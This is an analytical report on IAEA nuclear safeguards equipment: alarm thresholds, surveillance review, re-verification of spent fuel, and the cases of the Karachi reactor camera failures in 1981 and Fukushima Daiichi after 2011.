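Raising the trigger threshold from three to five standard deviations cuts false triggers several thousandfold with little loss of sensitivity. In the simulation, a full cylinder of uranium enriched to 5% would have triggered the camera in essentially all cases when moved past the detector at walking pace. The simulated count rates could be wrong by a factor of two, and Curtis and Myjak had not yet tested the system in a plant.

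A higher threshold is much less useful against real changes in radiation that have an innocent cause. When an operator parks a declared cylinder near the detector, for example, the background rises and stays up. Curtis and Myjak suggested shielding the detector on three sides and recalculating the thresholds after each trigger, so that a parked cylinder would cause one alert and then become part of the background. The thresholds would stay fixed between triggers, because if they followed the background average continuously, an operator could avoid an alert by moving a cylinder slowly enough. With fixed thresholds, however, a detector whose readings drift with temperature would eventually set off the alarm.

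Some sensors have no workable alarm threshold. At Y-12, one type of radiation sensor had alarm limits meant to confirm that each container was still in place, but it was not sensitive enough for the low radiation levels in the vault. If removing a container changes the count by less than its random variation, any limit tight enough to detect the removal also causes constant false alarms.

Electronic faults can also look like tampering. *Containment and Surveillance* describes a radiation analyser, then under development, that would store the detector's voltage and current and the ambient temperature with each measurement. Either tampering or an ordinary detector failure would change one or more of these values, so the data would not show which had occurred.

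### Image review

Software that searches surveillance pictures for movement has traditionally compared their brightness. The sensor in the IAEA's current camera has 4,800 tiles at high resolution, each covering 256 pixels. If the average brightness of enough tiles changes by more than a set amount between pictures, the system records a scene change. A passing cask will trigger this, but so will a worker or, at a sensitive setting, a slight change in a shadow or reflection. Curtis and Myjak write that users typically need several reviews to find a balance between false alarms and missed movements.

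Users can run this check in the camera or afterwards on the review computer. When the check runs in the camera, only pictures with detected motion are stored, which saves storage and bandwidth in quiet places such as a spent fuel pond while the reactor is running. Otherwise, the camera takes pictures at fixed intervals and the review software looks for changes later. Inspectors can then mark the parts of the picture that matter and set the sensitivity for each.

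If inspectors suspect that the review software missed a movement, they can change its settings and run it again on the same pictures. They can't do this if the camera did the filtering, because it didn't save the pictures it filtered out.

Cameras in busy areas produce many false flags. A camera that takes one picture every ten seconds takes over 250,000 a month. *Containment and Surveillance* says scene-change detection can cut that number by a factor of up to 20, which would still leave about 12,500. An inspector who spent two seconds on each picture would need about seven hours to review that month's pictures from one camera. Curtis and Myjak estimate that a full review can lengthen an inspection by a day or more.

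Scene-change detection has had this problem from the start. In about 1981 Sandia built a scanner that projected surveillance film and copied each changed scene to a video disc. It worked well where hardly anything moved, but in busier places it copied so many scenes that the disc often filled up and the review stopped.

Triggering cameras by radiation would avoid much of this, because people walking past do not change the radiation count. Curtis and Myjak thought it might cut review time by up to a factor of 100. The trigger would miss an empty cylinder that was new or recently refurbished, because it would emit almost no radiation. This gap is tolerable if the concern is undeclared uranium entering the plant, because a cylinder bringing it in would be full.

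Machine learning could reduce false flags by learning to recognise a cask or cylinder instead of reacting to any change in brightness. Hasty and colleagues report that Brookhaven National Laboratory developed algorithms under the US Support Program to flag movement in surveillance video, and that the IAEA was still evaluating them in 2020. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, a 2022 IAEA paper by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, describes artificial intelligence as the basis of the agency's next review software. Neither these accounts nor the IAEA's report on the deep-learning software it later authorised in Canada gives a rate of false flags or missed events, so it is hard to judge how much the software has improved on the old method.

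The rate of missed events is also harder to measure than the rate of false alarms. A month of pictures from a quiet store contains plenty of innocent scenes but perhaps ten real cask movements. If the software finds all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to find about 300 movements without missing any. Testers can collect that many by pooling sites or staging movements, but software that recognises ordinary movements might still miss one that someone has tried to disguise. Hasty and colleagues offered the cameras already in the Savannah River store, which had no security role, as a source of realistic footage.

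### Clearing an alert

If an EOSS seal on a spent fuel cask records a 40-second opening, IAEA staff can start by checking the seal's three logs. One lists the openings and closings of the fibre. Another lists users who logged on and possible attacks, such as refused requests from the network. The third holds health data, including battery use and the highest and lowest temperatures. A nearly flat battery would support an innocent explanation, while a refused request shortly before the opening would suggest tampering.

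Staff may be able to recover messages that did not arrive. The sensors Schoeneman describes keep signed copies of their messages in memory, and the unit that collects the data keeps another set. Either can hold several years of messages in normal use.

Next they can check a second device. If a camera covered the cask at ten past two and its pictures show nobody there, a fault in the seal becomes much more likely. The Y-12 engineers set their camera to take one picture whenever a seal opened, but found that one was not enough. They planned to store pictures at regular intervals as well, so that an inspector could see what happened just before and after the event. The current camera can save up to eight pictures from before a trigger and 255 from after it. Two cameras are better than one, because one may have a blocked view or be knocked out of position.

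The operator's records may contain a simple explanation for an alert, such as a maintenance job. They are stronger evidence if the operator wrote them before the IAEA asked. At enrichment plants, operators enter cylinder movements in a secure database that inspectors call a mailbox. It timestamps each entry and does not allow later changes, so an operator cannot backdate an entry to explain away an alert.

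If an alarm is still unexplained, an inspector has to check in person. This can be difficult with spent fuel. In German stores, the casks are about six metres high and the seals are on top. According to Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues, replacing a seal there takes longer and exposes people to more radiation than checking it in place or remotely.

Staff in Vienna check the markings on returned metal cap seals, and look and feel for anything odd. The work takes about two staff and is "relatively subjective", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA verifies about 16,000 metal caps a year, which works out at roughly 13 minutes each. Inspectors can check a COBRA fibre-optic seal on site by shining light through it and comparing the pattern with a picture taken at installation.

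Gonçalves and colleagues saw judgements of this sort as a reason not to attempt a mathematical measure of how well seals and cameras perform. Their reasoning may hold for the final verdict on a scratched seal, but it is less convincing for false alarms, because the IAEA could count the alerts in a year and calculate the share that it traced to an innocent cause.

### Sensitivity and repeated alarms

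A sensor can be set too sensitive or not sensitive enough. At Savannah River, Koenig and colleagues found that their tags did not register shocks from normal handling, so they lowered the threshold from 15 to 1 to pick up more. At Y-12, the engineers made their motion sensor slower to report. Both changes were reasonable for a trial, but over years of routine use staff are mostly under pressure to reduce sensitivity, because they deal with false alarms every week and may never see a real diversion.

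Requiring two sensors to agree can reduce false alarms without raising either sensor's threshold. For example, a camera might record only when both radiation and movement change. The IAEA's current camera accepts several triggers but responds to any one of them, so Curtis and Myjak would have needed an external circuit to require both. Requiring both also misses more events. If each sensor independently detects 99% of movements, the pair detects about 98%, and an intruder can stop the camera from being triggered by disabling either sensor.

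Most alerts are innocent because real diversions are very rare, and better sensors will not change that. Hospital staff who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly or ignore some of them, which doctors call alarm fatigue. Similarly, an inspector who has dismissed 500 shadows in a row could easily dismiss the next picture too quickly. The trials did not measure this effect, and it may be weaker for someone reviewing pictures at a desk than for a nurse with other patients to attend to.

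A state planning a diversion could deliberately cause false alarms, shaking a seal or flicking the lights every few nights for months, until the IAEA lowered the sensitivity or its reviewers stopped looking closely. The agency can limit the effect by keeping the unfiltered data and recording who changed each threshold, when and why, so that inspectors can later rerun the review at the old setting.

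## How often failures forced re-verification, and what it took

The IAEA's yearly totals do not show how often gaps in the record force inspectors to re-verify material. In its annual report for 2000, the IAEA reported 2,467 inspections, 25,484 verified seals and 5,226 reviewed video tapes, but gave no figure for re-verifications. The nearest published measure is the share of facilities where the agency met its inspection goals.

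### Inspection goals in 2000 and 2010

In 2000 the IAEA had two goals for each facility. To meet the quantity goal, inspectors had to do enough to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity of material during a set period, usually a year. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. To meet the timeliness goal, inspectors had to check often enough during the year to detect an abrupt diversion.

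The 2017 FDD paper reproduces results from the IAEA's implementation report for 2000. The agency fully met the quantity goal at 86% of power reactors, partly met it at 8% and did not meet it at 6%. Where it partly met the goal, inspectors had covered the most likely ways of diverting material but had not finished everything else.

FDD gives a total of 182 power reactors, but the counts behind these percentages add up to 184 for quantity (158, 15 and 11) and 172 for timeliness (155, 13 and 4). The 4 is listed as 8% of reactors, so it should probably be 14, which is 8% of 182 and brings the timeliness counts to the stated total. The 158 is listed as 86%, so it should probably be 156, since 158 would be 87%. The table below uses the corrected figures.

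| Type of facility | Quantity goal met in full, 2000 | Timeliness goal met in full, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 156 of 182 (86%) | 155 of 182 (85%) | 178 of 194 (92%) |
| Reprocessing | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication | 34 of 38 (89%) | 38 of 38 (100%) | 41 of 52 (79%) |
| Other facilities | 109 of 119 (92%) | 105 of 119 (88%) | 218 of 235 (93%) |
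| All | 308 of 352 (88%) | 309 of 352 (88%) | 455 of 503 (90%) |

The 2010 column combines four groups of states that the IAEA reported separately, and covers only the facilities it evaluated.

The improvement at power reactors may not be real, because by 2010 the IAEA no longer reported the two goals separately. The share of reactors that met both goals in 2000 was between 71% and 85%, depending on how many missed both. The IAEA also changed its approach to inspections between 2000 and 2010.

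In 2000 the IAEA also published results for direct-use material, which can be made into a weapon without enriching it or irradiating it in a reactor. Fifty-eight facilities held such material in unirradiated form, the easiest to use. The agency met the quantity goal in full at 93% of them and in part at 2%, so it missed the goal entirely at about three facilities.

Despite these misses, the IAEA (2001) concluded that all material under safeguards had stayed in peaceful use or was otherwise adequately accounted for. According to FDD, a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. The IAEA reviews the reasons and asks the state to correct the problem.

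### Why the figures only set a limit

In 2000, 44 facilities missed the quantity goal and 43 missed the timeliness goal, so between 44 and 87 missed at least one, depending on the overlap. Equipment failures must account for fewer than that, because inspections also fall short for other reasons. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that several states had delayed inspectors' access to a site. In the early 1990s the IAEA lacked the money to maintain its equipment or meet its inspection goals, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation and Safety*.

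In its report for 2000, the IAEA analysed the causes of each missed goal without naming the facility or the country, but FDD does not reproduce the analysis. According to FDD, the IAEA responded to such findings with more rugged instruments, new verification methods, and requests for more cooperation from states and operators. Equipment was therefore one cause among several, but its share is unclear.

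In the 2010 results, the IAEA did worst at conversion and fuel fabrication plants and at enrichment plants, with 79% each. Inspectors at these plants depend heavily on weighing and sampling, so camera and seal failures probably caused fewer of the misses there than at reactors.

The goal figures do not limit the number of re-verifications, because the IAEA still meets its goal if a camera fails and inspectors re-verify the fuel in time. A reactor with three camera failures and three prompt re-verifications gets the same result as one with no failures.

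A rough estimate suggests that such cases were common. Gartner and Dawes put the reliability of the IAEA's main video system at over 98% for a 90-day period. If 2% of the 5,226 tapes that staff reviewed in 2000 were defective, about 100 tapes would have been bad, more than twice the number of facilities that missed the timeliness goal for any reason. Some tapes covered less than 90 days, and several bad ones may have come from the same plant. But unless the failures were concentrated at a few sites, second devices or prompt re-verification must have made up for many of them.

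### The dispute over reporting

By 2010 the IAEA had dropped both the case-by-case analysis and the results for direct-use material. FDD found that the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016) gave no goal results, only the numbers of facilities, inspections and days of work.

The IAEA moved away from goals for single facilities partly because Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and inspections of declared material were not designed to find it. In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, asked for an integrated and cost-effective system and for cheaper inspections. The agency then planned to shift resources from routine inspections to evaluations of whole states and visits aimed at finding undeclared activities. It was also short of money, estimating that its mandated work for 2002–2003 would cost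 more than $110 million, while a budget with no real growth would provide $82.1 million.

FDD accepts that this change explains part of the shift in reporting. But it objects that the IAEA's internal guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each facility and state, so the agency should still have the results. It argues that member states need those results to judge whether the problems in the reports affect the overall conclusions.

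Confidentiality is a better reason to withhold some figures than others. In 2015, one of the four groups of states had only two power reactors under safeguards, so a result of "one out of two" would have nearly identified a country. But the IAEA could avoid this by combining the groups, as the table above does for 2010. It could also publish the causes of missed goals without giving locations, as it did in 2000.

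The IAEA was also slow to replace the old measure. In 2005 GAO found that the agency had no system for measuring how well its strengthened safeguards detected undeclared activities. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) recommended clearer performance metrics. FDD has the better argument on this point, because the new approach is a good reason to give facility goals less weight but does not explain why the IAEA stopped publishing them.

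Equipment became more important over the same period. In states where the IAEA had fully introduced the new approach, the number of power reactors under safeguards rose from 186 in 2010 to 217 in 2015, while the time inspectors spent at them fell from 1,523 person-days to 1,136.

### When inspectors must re-verify

Under dual containment and surveillance, the IAEA can accept the failure of one device if the other has a conclusive record. If neither does, the agency has to judge whether the material could have moved during the gap. According to *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* (2014), confidence in the record is a matter of degree and depends on the time since the last measurement, what surveillance covered, whether the data are authentic, and what the agency knows about how its systems fail.

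The deadline for re-verification depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months and of low-enriched uranium within a year, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. An expert group recommended the original detection times in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, according to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. A late re-verification therefore missed an IAEA goal but did not breach the safeguards agreement.

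Under its criteria for 2000, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goal if inspectors did every required check on time and resolved any anomaly within a set period. It still partly met the goal if they did the checks in more than 70% of the intervals and overran the period for resolving anomalies by no more than 30%.

At a spent fuel pond with four three-month intervals a year, the IAEA still met the goal in part if it missed one interval, which left 75% of the intervals, but not if it missed two, which left 50%. At a plutonium store with monthly checks, it could miss three intervals and still meet the goal in part, but not four. If the limit for resolving an anomaly was 90 days, the IAEA still met the goal in part by re-verifying after 115 days, but not after 120.

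Under the present rules, the IAEA has more discretion. In a report on safeguards during the pandemic, the IAEA (2021) explained that it may adjust its yearly plan for a state and schedule follow-up work if inspectors cannot carry out a planned activity or the agency does not meet a technical objective.

### Re-verifying a spent fuel pond

Fuel in a pond is fairly easy to re-verify because the assemblies stand upright in racks under clear water. Inspectors can work from a bridge above them in four steps, each ruling out a more elaborate deception than the last.

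Inspectors first count the assemblies and compare the total with the operator's records. This reveals an empty position but not a dummy. They then read the serial numbers on the tops of the assemblies, usually with an underwater camera. The numbers show which assembly should be in each position, but someone could engrave a real assembly's number on a dummy.

The third step uses Cherenkov light, the blue and ultraviolet glow that appears when electrons travel through water faster than light does. Gamma rays from spent fuel set these electrons moving. An inspector looks straight down through an ultraviolet-sensitive viewer and checks for the bright pattern between the fuel rods. A steel dummy does not produce this pattern itself, although it may pick up some light from its neighbours. The glow weakens as fuel ages, so old fuel is harder to judge.

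If the glow is too faint or the result is doubtful, the inspector lowers a gamma detector over the assembly. Caesium-137, which forms when uranium splits, emits gamma rays of 662 keV. A clear signal at that energy confirms that the item is irradiated fuel, but it does not show whether somebody has removed rods. To check for that, the IAEA has a tomograph, which builds an image of the individual rods from the gamma rays they emit. According to the IAEA, it used the tomograph in 2019 to verify rods in closed containers in ponds. All these methods depend on knowing where the fuel is, so they can't be used on much of the damaged fuel at Fukushima.

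Inspectors can count every assembly but normally measure only a random sample. If a pond holds N assemblies and a state would have to replace r of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to measure is about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. A used assembly from a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, contains roughly 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium, so r is two. For a pond of 1,000 such assemblies, assuming one minute for each Cherenkov check and five for each gamma measurement, the work would be:

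| Chance of finding the diversion | Assemblies to measure | Cherenkov checks | Gamma measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 106 | 2 hours | 9 hours |
| 50% | 293 | 5 hours | 24 hours |
| 90% | 684 | 11 hours | 57 hours |

A Cherenkov check of a pond therefore takes one or two working days even at the highest level. Gamma measurements could take more than a week, during which the operator could not easily use the bridge to move fuel.

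### The cost in inspector-days

Published inspection figures allow a rough estimate of the inspector time that re-verification takes. At power reactors in states with the new approach, 580 inspections in 2015 took 1,136 person-days, or about two each. The IAEA could have had 63 camera system failures in 2014, the upper estimate from its reliability target. If each had required one extra inspection of that length, the total would have been about 126 person-days, less than 2% of the 7,211 person-days that FDD's tables show for 2015.

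A visit to re-measure a whole pond would take longer than an average inspection. At ten person-days per failure, the total would be 630 person-days, or about 9% of the inspection effort. The actual total is probably well below that, because a second device or a short gap would often make a visit unnecessary, and inspectors could combine some re-verifications with planned visits. Neither estimate includes travel or the operator's time, and neither applies to fuel in dry storage, where a single re-verification could be a major operation.

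### Sealed dry casks

A typical dry cask is a sealed metal canister inside a thick shell of metal or concrete. Older designs hold as few as four assemblies from a pressurised water reactor, while newer ones hold up to 33, according to Argonne National Laboratory. A cask with 33 assemblies contains about 150 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 18 significant quantities.

Once the cask lid is on, an inspector cannot count the assemblies, read their numbers or see any Cherenkov light. The shell blocks most of the radiation, and the fuel blocks much of the rest. By a rough estimate, one assembly weakens the 662 keV gamma rays crossing it by a factor of more than 10,000, except for any that pass between the rods. A gamma detector outside the cask therefore receives almost none from the assemblies in the middle.

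Neutrons penetrate better, so they are more useful for a fingerprint, a measurement taken when inspectors know what is in the cask and repeated later for comparison. But one assembly out of 33 contributes only about 3% of the neutrons on average. Most neutrons from spent fuel of this age come from curium-244, which has a half-life of 18 years, so the count falls by almost 4% a year, or about a third in ten years, even with every assembly still in place. Inspectors would have to correct for this decay very precisely and put the detector back in the same position to notice that one assembly was missing.

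Opening the cask would settle the matter, but someone would have to take it back to a pond or a heavily shielded room, then unload and reload it. This would expose workers to radiation and occupy the plant's equipment. If the operator has already dismantled the pond, there may be nowhere on site to do it.

The IAEA has therefore focused mainly on measuring fuel before the lid goes on and then preserving continuity of knowledge. In 2000 it built a database of fingerprints for canisters of spent fuel in India and introduced better measurements for fuel going into dry storage in Armenia. In Kazakhstan it monitored the packing of nearly 2,800 items from a fast breeder reactor (one designed to produce plutonium), using a neutron counter to check the quantity of material and a continuous monitoring system to track it.

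In 2019 the IAEA also authorised inspectors to use laser mapping to verify casks in dry stores. A scan of a cask's surface can confirm that it is the same cask as before, but not that its contents are unchanged.

Argonne defines very long-term storage as more than 50 years, and some fuel may stay in casks for over a century. At the IAEA's usual ten-year equipment life, a century of storage would take about ten generations of cameras and seals, each taking over from the last without a break. With an MTBF of 150 months, a single system would fail about four times in 50 years and would have a 2% chance of lasting that long without a failure.

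Two independent systems are much more reliable than one. If inspectors repair faults every three months, the chance that both systems fail within the same three months at least once in 50 years is about 8%. In a store of 100 casks, each with its own pair of seals, about eight would lose both seals in that time. Seals of the same age may wear out together, which would raise that number.

Argonne recommended fingerprints that stay usable for decades, ultrasonic seals that report tampering immediately, and planned replacement of cameras and seals. It also proposed designing casks so that inspectors can verify the contents from outside, although this would not help with casks that are already full.

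## The Karachi reactor in 1981, when camera failures raised suspicion

Inspectors can restore continuity of knowledge by counting the fuel in a pond only if they know how many items should be there. In 1981 the IAEA was no longer sure of that number at the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant in Pakistan, a 137-megawatt CANDU reactor that Canada had supplied. The plant's surveillance cameras were failing often in the same months, and some officials in Washington suspected that Pakistan was taking fuel for a bomb.

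The IAEA's reports to its Board were confidential, so most of the public record comes from newspapers and the trade press. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Pakistan Nuclear Chronology* (2011) summarises many of these articles, though its compilers could not verify all the claims in them. The United States has also declassified an intelligence memo from August 1981.

### How home-made fuel broke the count

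Pakistan had not joined the NPT. The IAEA could inspect the reactor only because Canada had made inspections a condition of sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *On the trail of the A-Bomb makers; Antinuclear battle nears climax*. Canada stopped supplying fuel in 1976 because Pakistan would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. In September 1980 Pakistan announced that it had built its own fuel plant, which it did not allow the IAEA to monitor, according to Spector's *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (1984).

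Until then, inspectors could rely on a simple balance:

bundles delivered = fresh bundles in store + bundles in the reactor + used bundles in the pond

When all the fuel came from Canada, the IAEA knew exactly how many bundles Pakistan had received, and a shortfall in its count meant that a bundle had gone missing. Once Pakistan had its own fuel plant, it could make a bundle without declaring it, irradiate it and take it away. The IAEA would not have counted that bundle as received or expected to find it, so its records would balance even if Pakistan had removed hundreds.

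In most power reactors, operators have to shut the reactor down and open it to change the fuel, so an intact seal on the closed reactor shows that nobody has changed any. In a CANDU reactor like Karachi's, machines lock onto the ends of a horizontal fuel channel, push fresh bundles in and take used ones out while the reactor runs. An operator could therefore secretly add extra fuel on any day, so the IAEA had to watch the whole route that used fuel takes. In 1982 its cameras covered the exit from the core, the canal to the pond, and the pond itself. In 1981 Karachi had no bundle counter, a radiation detector that would have given inspectors a total to compare with the operator's log.

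The cameras were probably the IAEA's usual 8-mm type, whose film held 7,200 pictures. That allowed a picture every six minutes if inspectors changed the film monthly, or every twelve if they changed it every two months. Press reports conflict on how often inspectors came. Reports from September 1981 described monthly visits, but in November 1982 the Washington Post reported that Pakistan had agreed to double the frequency to once a month. On either schedule, a camera that jammed in the first week would leave most of the period uncovered.

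A single jammed camera would not have let Pakistan divert enough fuel for a bomb. The reactor's core held about 2,000 fuel bundles, each with about 13 kilograms of uranium. After a normal stay in the core, a bundle contains, by a rough estimate, 45 grams of plutonium, so a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would take about 180 bundles. Plutonium from briefly irradiated fuel is better for weapons, but there is less of it, perhaps 13 grams a bundle, so Pakistan would have needed about 600 bundles.

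### What the IAEA and the CIA concluded

In February 1981 the IAEA reported that its October 1980 inspection had been "satisfactory" and that its inventory showed no diversion. That month Pakistan began loading fuel it had made itself. Inspectors watched 75 of these bundles being loaded and became convinced that they needed more surveillance. In April the agency told Pakistan that the safeguards would have to be upgraded.

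The CIA's *Warning Report* (1981), dated 20 August, has one paragraph on the reactor. It refers to IAEA findings on the "inadequacy of safeguards" there, then adds in brackets that, on a preliminary analysis, a large amount of irradiated fuel "could have been diverted from the plant in recent months", possibly with enough plutonium for one nuclear explosive. The CIA did not name the source of this analysis or attribute it to the IAEA. "Could have been" means only that diversion was possible, and a footnote explains that the series covered possible developments that would damage US interests, many of which would not happen.

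The entry for this memo in the Wilson Center's *Warning Report* (1981) describes it as a response to "an IAEA report that Pakistan diverted plutonium", but the memo mentions no such report. The IAEA had said only that its safeguards were too weak to rule out diversion.

On 17 September the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the Board in private that with existing inspections the agency could not certify that no diversion had taken place (Spector dates the statement to October). According to Spector, the agency had never before reached such a finding about any facility. The full text of the statement does not appear to be public, so this wording comes from press accounts.

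About a week later the head of the US State Department's intelligence bureau said that the IAEA had found no violations in Pakistan and had accounted for all nuclear materials. His statement is compatible with Eklund's, because inspectors could account for every declared bundle without knowing whether there were undeclared ones.

The camera failures became public on 30 September, when the New York Times reported that US officials were studying "anomalies" and "irregularities" at the plant. These included a high failure rate of surveillance equipment and problems in accounting for spent fuel. The officials conceded that they had no definite proof of diversion. The Christian Science Monitor summarized the story the next day under the headline *US thinks Pakistan using A-power fuel for weapons* (1981), but reported only that Pakistan "may have diverted" fuel.

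The leaks came while Congress was considering a $3.2 billion aid package for Pakistan, and Senator Alan Cranston had just accused the Reagan administration of withholding information about Pakistan's nuclear progress. Officials on both sides of the dispute had reasons to present the evidence selectively.

Hans Blix, who succeeded Eklund late in 1981, gave the clearest public statement of the IAEA's position in December 1982. "We cannot ensure that the diversion is not taking place," he said, but added that the agency could not "say for certain that they were diverting material".

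### Faulty cameras or hidden removals

The cameras may have failed without tampering. The plant stands on the hot, humid coast near Karachi. In December 1981 Pakistan agreed, among other changes, to the cameras being treated with silica gel, which absorbs moisture, so the IAEA evidently thought that the climate was part of the problem. In 1982 the agency also wanted backups for the monitors that ran the cameras and recorded their pictures, because the existing ones were prone to malfunction. Its film cameras also sometimes failed at sites that nobody suspected.

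The accounting problems may also have had an innocent cause. CANDU bundles are half a metre long, and operators commonly store them in stacked trays, where an inspector looking down sees mainly the top layer. Pakistan refused to arrange its spent fuel as the IAEA wanted, and by early 1982 the agency could not verify the number of bundles at the plant.

It is also unclear what Pakistan would have done with stolen fuel, since it needed a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. In late 1980 US intelligence thought a small plant near Rawalpindi, known as New Labs, was almost complete, but Spector found no sign that it had started operating by mid-1984. Pakistan was also building a uranium enrichment plant outside safeguards, which offered a route to a bomb without breaking any agreement with the IAEA.

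The case for suspicion rests mainly on motive and timing. Pakistan was pursuing nuclear weapons, and its secret purchases of weapons technology had increased by 1982, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. A US document from November 1981 describes the fuel in the Karachi pond as the bulk of the country's plutonium (National Security Archive, 1981). Pakistan had reportedly also obtained up to 100 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Libya without IAEA monitoring, enough for several thousand fuel bundles if its fuel plant could make them. US officials noticed the run of camera failures in the months after the first Pakistani-made fuel went into the reactor. An Indian diplomat claimed to have evidence that Pakistan was irradiating fuel for short periods, although India was not a neutral source. Munir Ahmad Khan, the head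 of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, denied the claim.

Pakistan's resistance to better monitoring also looked suspicious, especially its refusal to install bundle counters, which would have revealed extra fuel most directly. But the government had a legal argument, since it had accepted inspections as part of the purchase from Canada and saw the new demands as renegotiating that contract. Canada had by then stopped supplying fuel, which must have made the demands less welcome. President Zia ul-Haq said in November 1982 that Pakistan would accept tougher inspections if every country had to, but would resist pressure on Pakistan alone. A government with nothing to hide could have taken the same position, so the refusals are weak evidence of diversion.

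Some of Pakistan's objections were less convincing. It would not let developed film leave the country because it feared revealing industrial secrets, though the reactor was a Canadian design. In November 1981 its ambassador to the United Nations objected to an extra camera at the spent fuel pond, but Pakistan accepted closed-circuit television there within weeks.

### What Pakistan accepted

The negotiations took about two years, and Pakistan gave way on one item at a time.

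| IAEA request | Pakistan's response |
|---|---|
| Protect the cameras from heat and damp | Agreed by December 1981 |
| More dosimeters to measure gamma radiation | Agreed by December 1981 |
| Closed-circuit television around the pond | Agreed by December 1981 |
| Move the cameras | Refused in October 1981, agreed for some cameras by January 1982 |
| Bundle counters | Refused in October 1981, agreed in November 1982 |
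| Monthly visits to service equipment and develop film | Agreed in November 1982 |
| Backup monitors in the control room | Refused as of September 1982 |
| A camera or seal at the emergency hatch | Refused as of December 1982 |

The hatch led out of the containment building. Removing fuel through it would have been difficult, but no camera covered it, so improving the other cameras would not close this gap.

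In June 1982 the New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the IAEA, in its safeguards report for 1981, had written that it could not adequately determine whether two countries had diverted material. The agency did not name them, but US officials identified them as India and Pakistan. Talks with India were going well, and the agency did not comment in the report on the talks with Pakistan.

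Pakistan agreed to most of the remaining equipment in November 1982, and Blix expected the bundle counter to be installed the following month. According to Spector, the IAEA believed by March 1983 that it could again safeguard the reactor properly. It is unclear how the two sides settled the hatch question.

The new equipment could not show what had happened before its installation. Even a perfect count of the pond in 1983 would have confirmed only that the declared bundles were present. Undeclared bundles might have passed through at any time after the fuel plant opened in September 1980 without leaving a gap in the racks. Re-verification, the usual remedy for a lost record, therefore did not work for this period.

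Outsiders could only estimate how much fuel might have been diverted. Spector thought Pakistan had probably not diverted enough plutonium for more than one or two devices, if it had diverted any. He noted that the reactor had run only intermittently, the fuel plant had reportedly produced trivial amounts of fuel, and the safeguards, though inadequate, still blocked some diversion routes. In normal operation the reactor made 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, which would be about 60 over the two and a half years in question. At Spector's figure of six to eight kilograms a weapon, two devices would have required roughly a fifth to a quarter of that.

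US sources told the *Washington Post* in November 1982 that Pakistan could have 10 to 20 kilograms of plutonium by February 1983, enough for one or two bombs. Two months earlier, *Nucleonics Week* had reported that knowledgeable sources thought Pakistan was a long way from diverting enough for one. Pakistan's finance minister said the reactor had run at 61% of capacity, while *Nucleonics Week* calculated 19.2% of its original capacity. The minister may have used a lower baseline, but the gap makes any estimate of the plutonium uncertain by a factor of up to three.

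### What the failure rate could show

US officials called the failure rate high, but no published account gives the number of failures or the rate officials compared it with. That comparison affects how unusual the failures look. Suppose that three cameras used one film each a month and that five of the year's 36 films failed. The IAEA's figure for its film cameras in 1986 implies a 4.3% failure rate, though it may not refer to monthly films. At that rate, five or more failures would happen by chance about 2% of the time. If heat and damp made the cameras four times as likely to fail, five or more would happen about 77% of the time.

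An analyst who had put the chance of diversion at one in five before seeing the failures, and who thought that a diverter would cause at least five with 90% probability, would reach very different conclusions depending on the comparison:

| Innocent failure rate per film | Chance of five or more innocent failures | Chance of diversion after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2% | About 92% |
| 17% | 77% | About 23% |

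The same five failures are therefore either near-proof of diversion or almost no evidence of it, depending on which of the two failure rates is correct. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how often identical cameras failed in similar heat and humidity at plants nobody suspected. Data from one reactor cannot provide that comparison, and the IAEA did not publish failure rates by site.

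The timing of the failures would have been more informative. If operators moved used fuel during a fifth of the hours in a year, the chance that five random failures would all begin during those hours would be 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. A diverter could disguise the pattern by causing extra failures at other times, but the higher failure rate would attract attention. Technicians could also have examined the failed cameras for corrosion or signs of tampering. If the IAEA made either check at Karachi, it does not appear to have published the result.

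## Fukushima Daiichi after 2011

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed cut the power to Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six boiling-water reactors on Japan's east coast that belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and partly melted. The site held 14,633 fuel assemblies, and the IAEA's surveillance cameras there also stopped. The cause was obvious, unlike at Karachi, where officials argued over why the cameras had failed.

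*Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest public account. Staff from the IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and TEPCO wrote it together, so it includes both the inspectors and those they inspect. They are open about what remains unverified, but there seems to be no independent account to compare with theirs.

### Seven months without inspectors

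The site had eight facilities under safeguards: the six reactors, a large common pond for spent fuel, and a building with nine dry casks. Inspectors verified the inventory of each facility once a year and made random inspections in between. Cameras and seals covered the time between inspections.

The seals were on the reactor cores and the casks. They needed no power from the plant, but radiation and wreckage kept inspectors from reaching those on the operating reactors. The same accident had cut the cameras' power, so having two kinds of device did not help.

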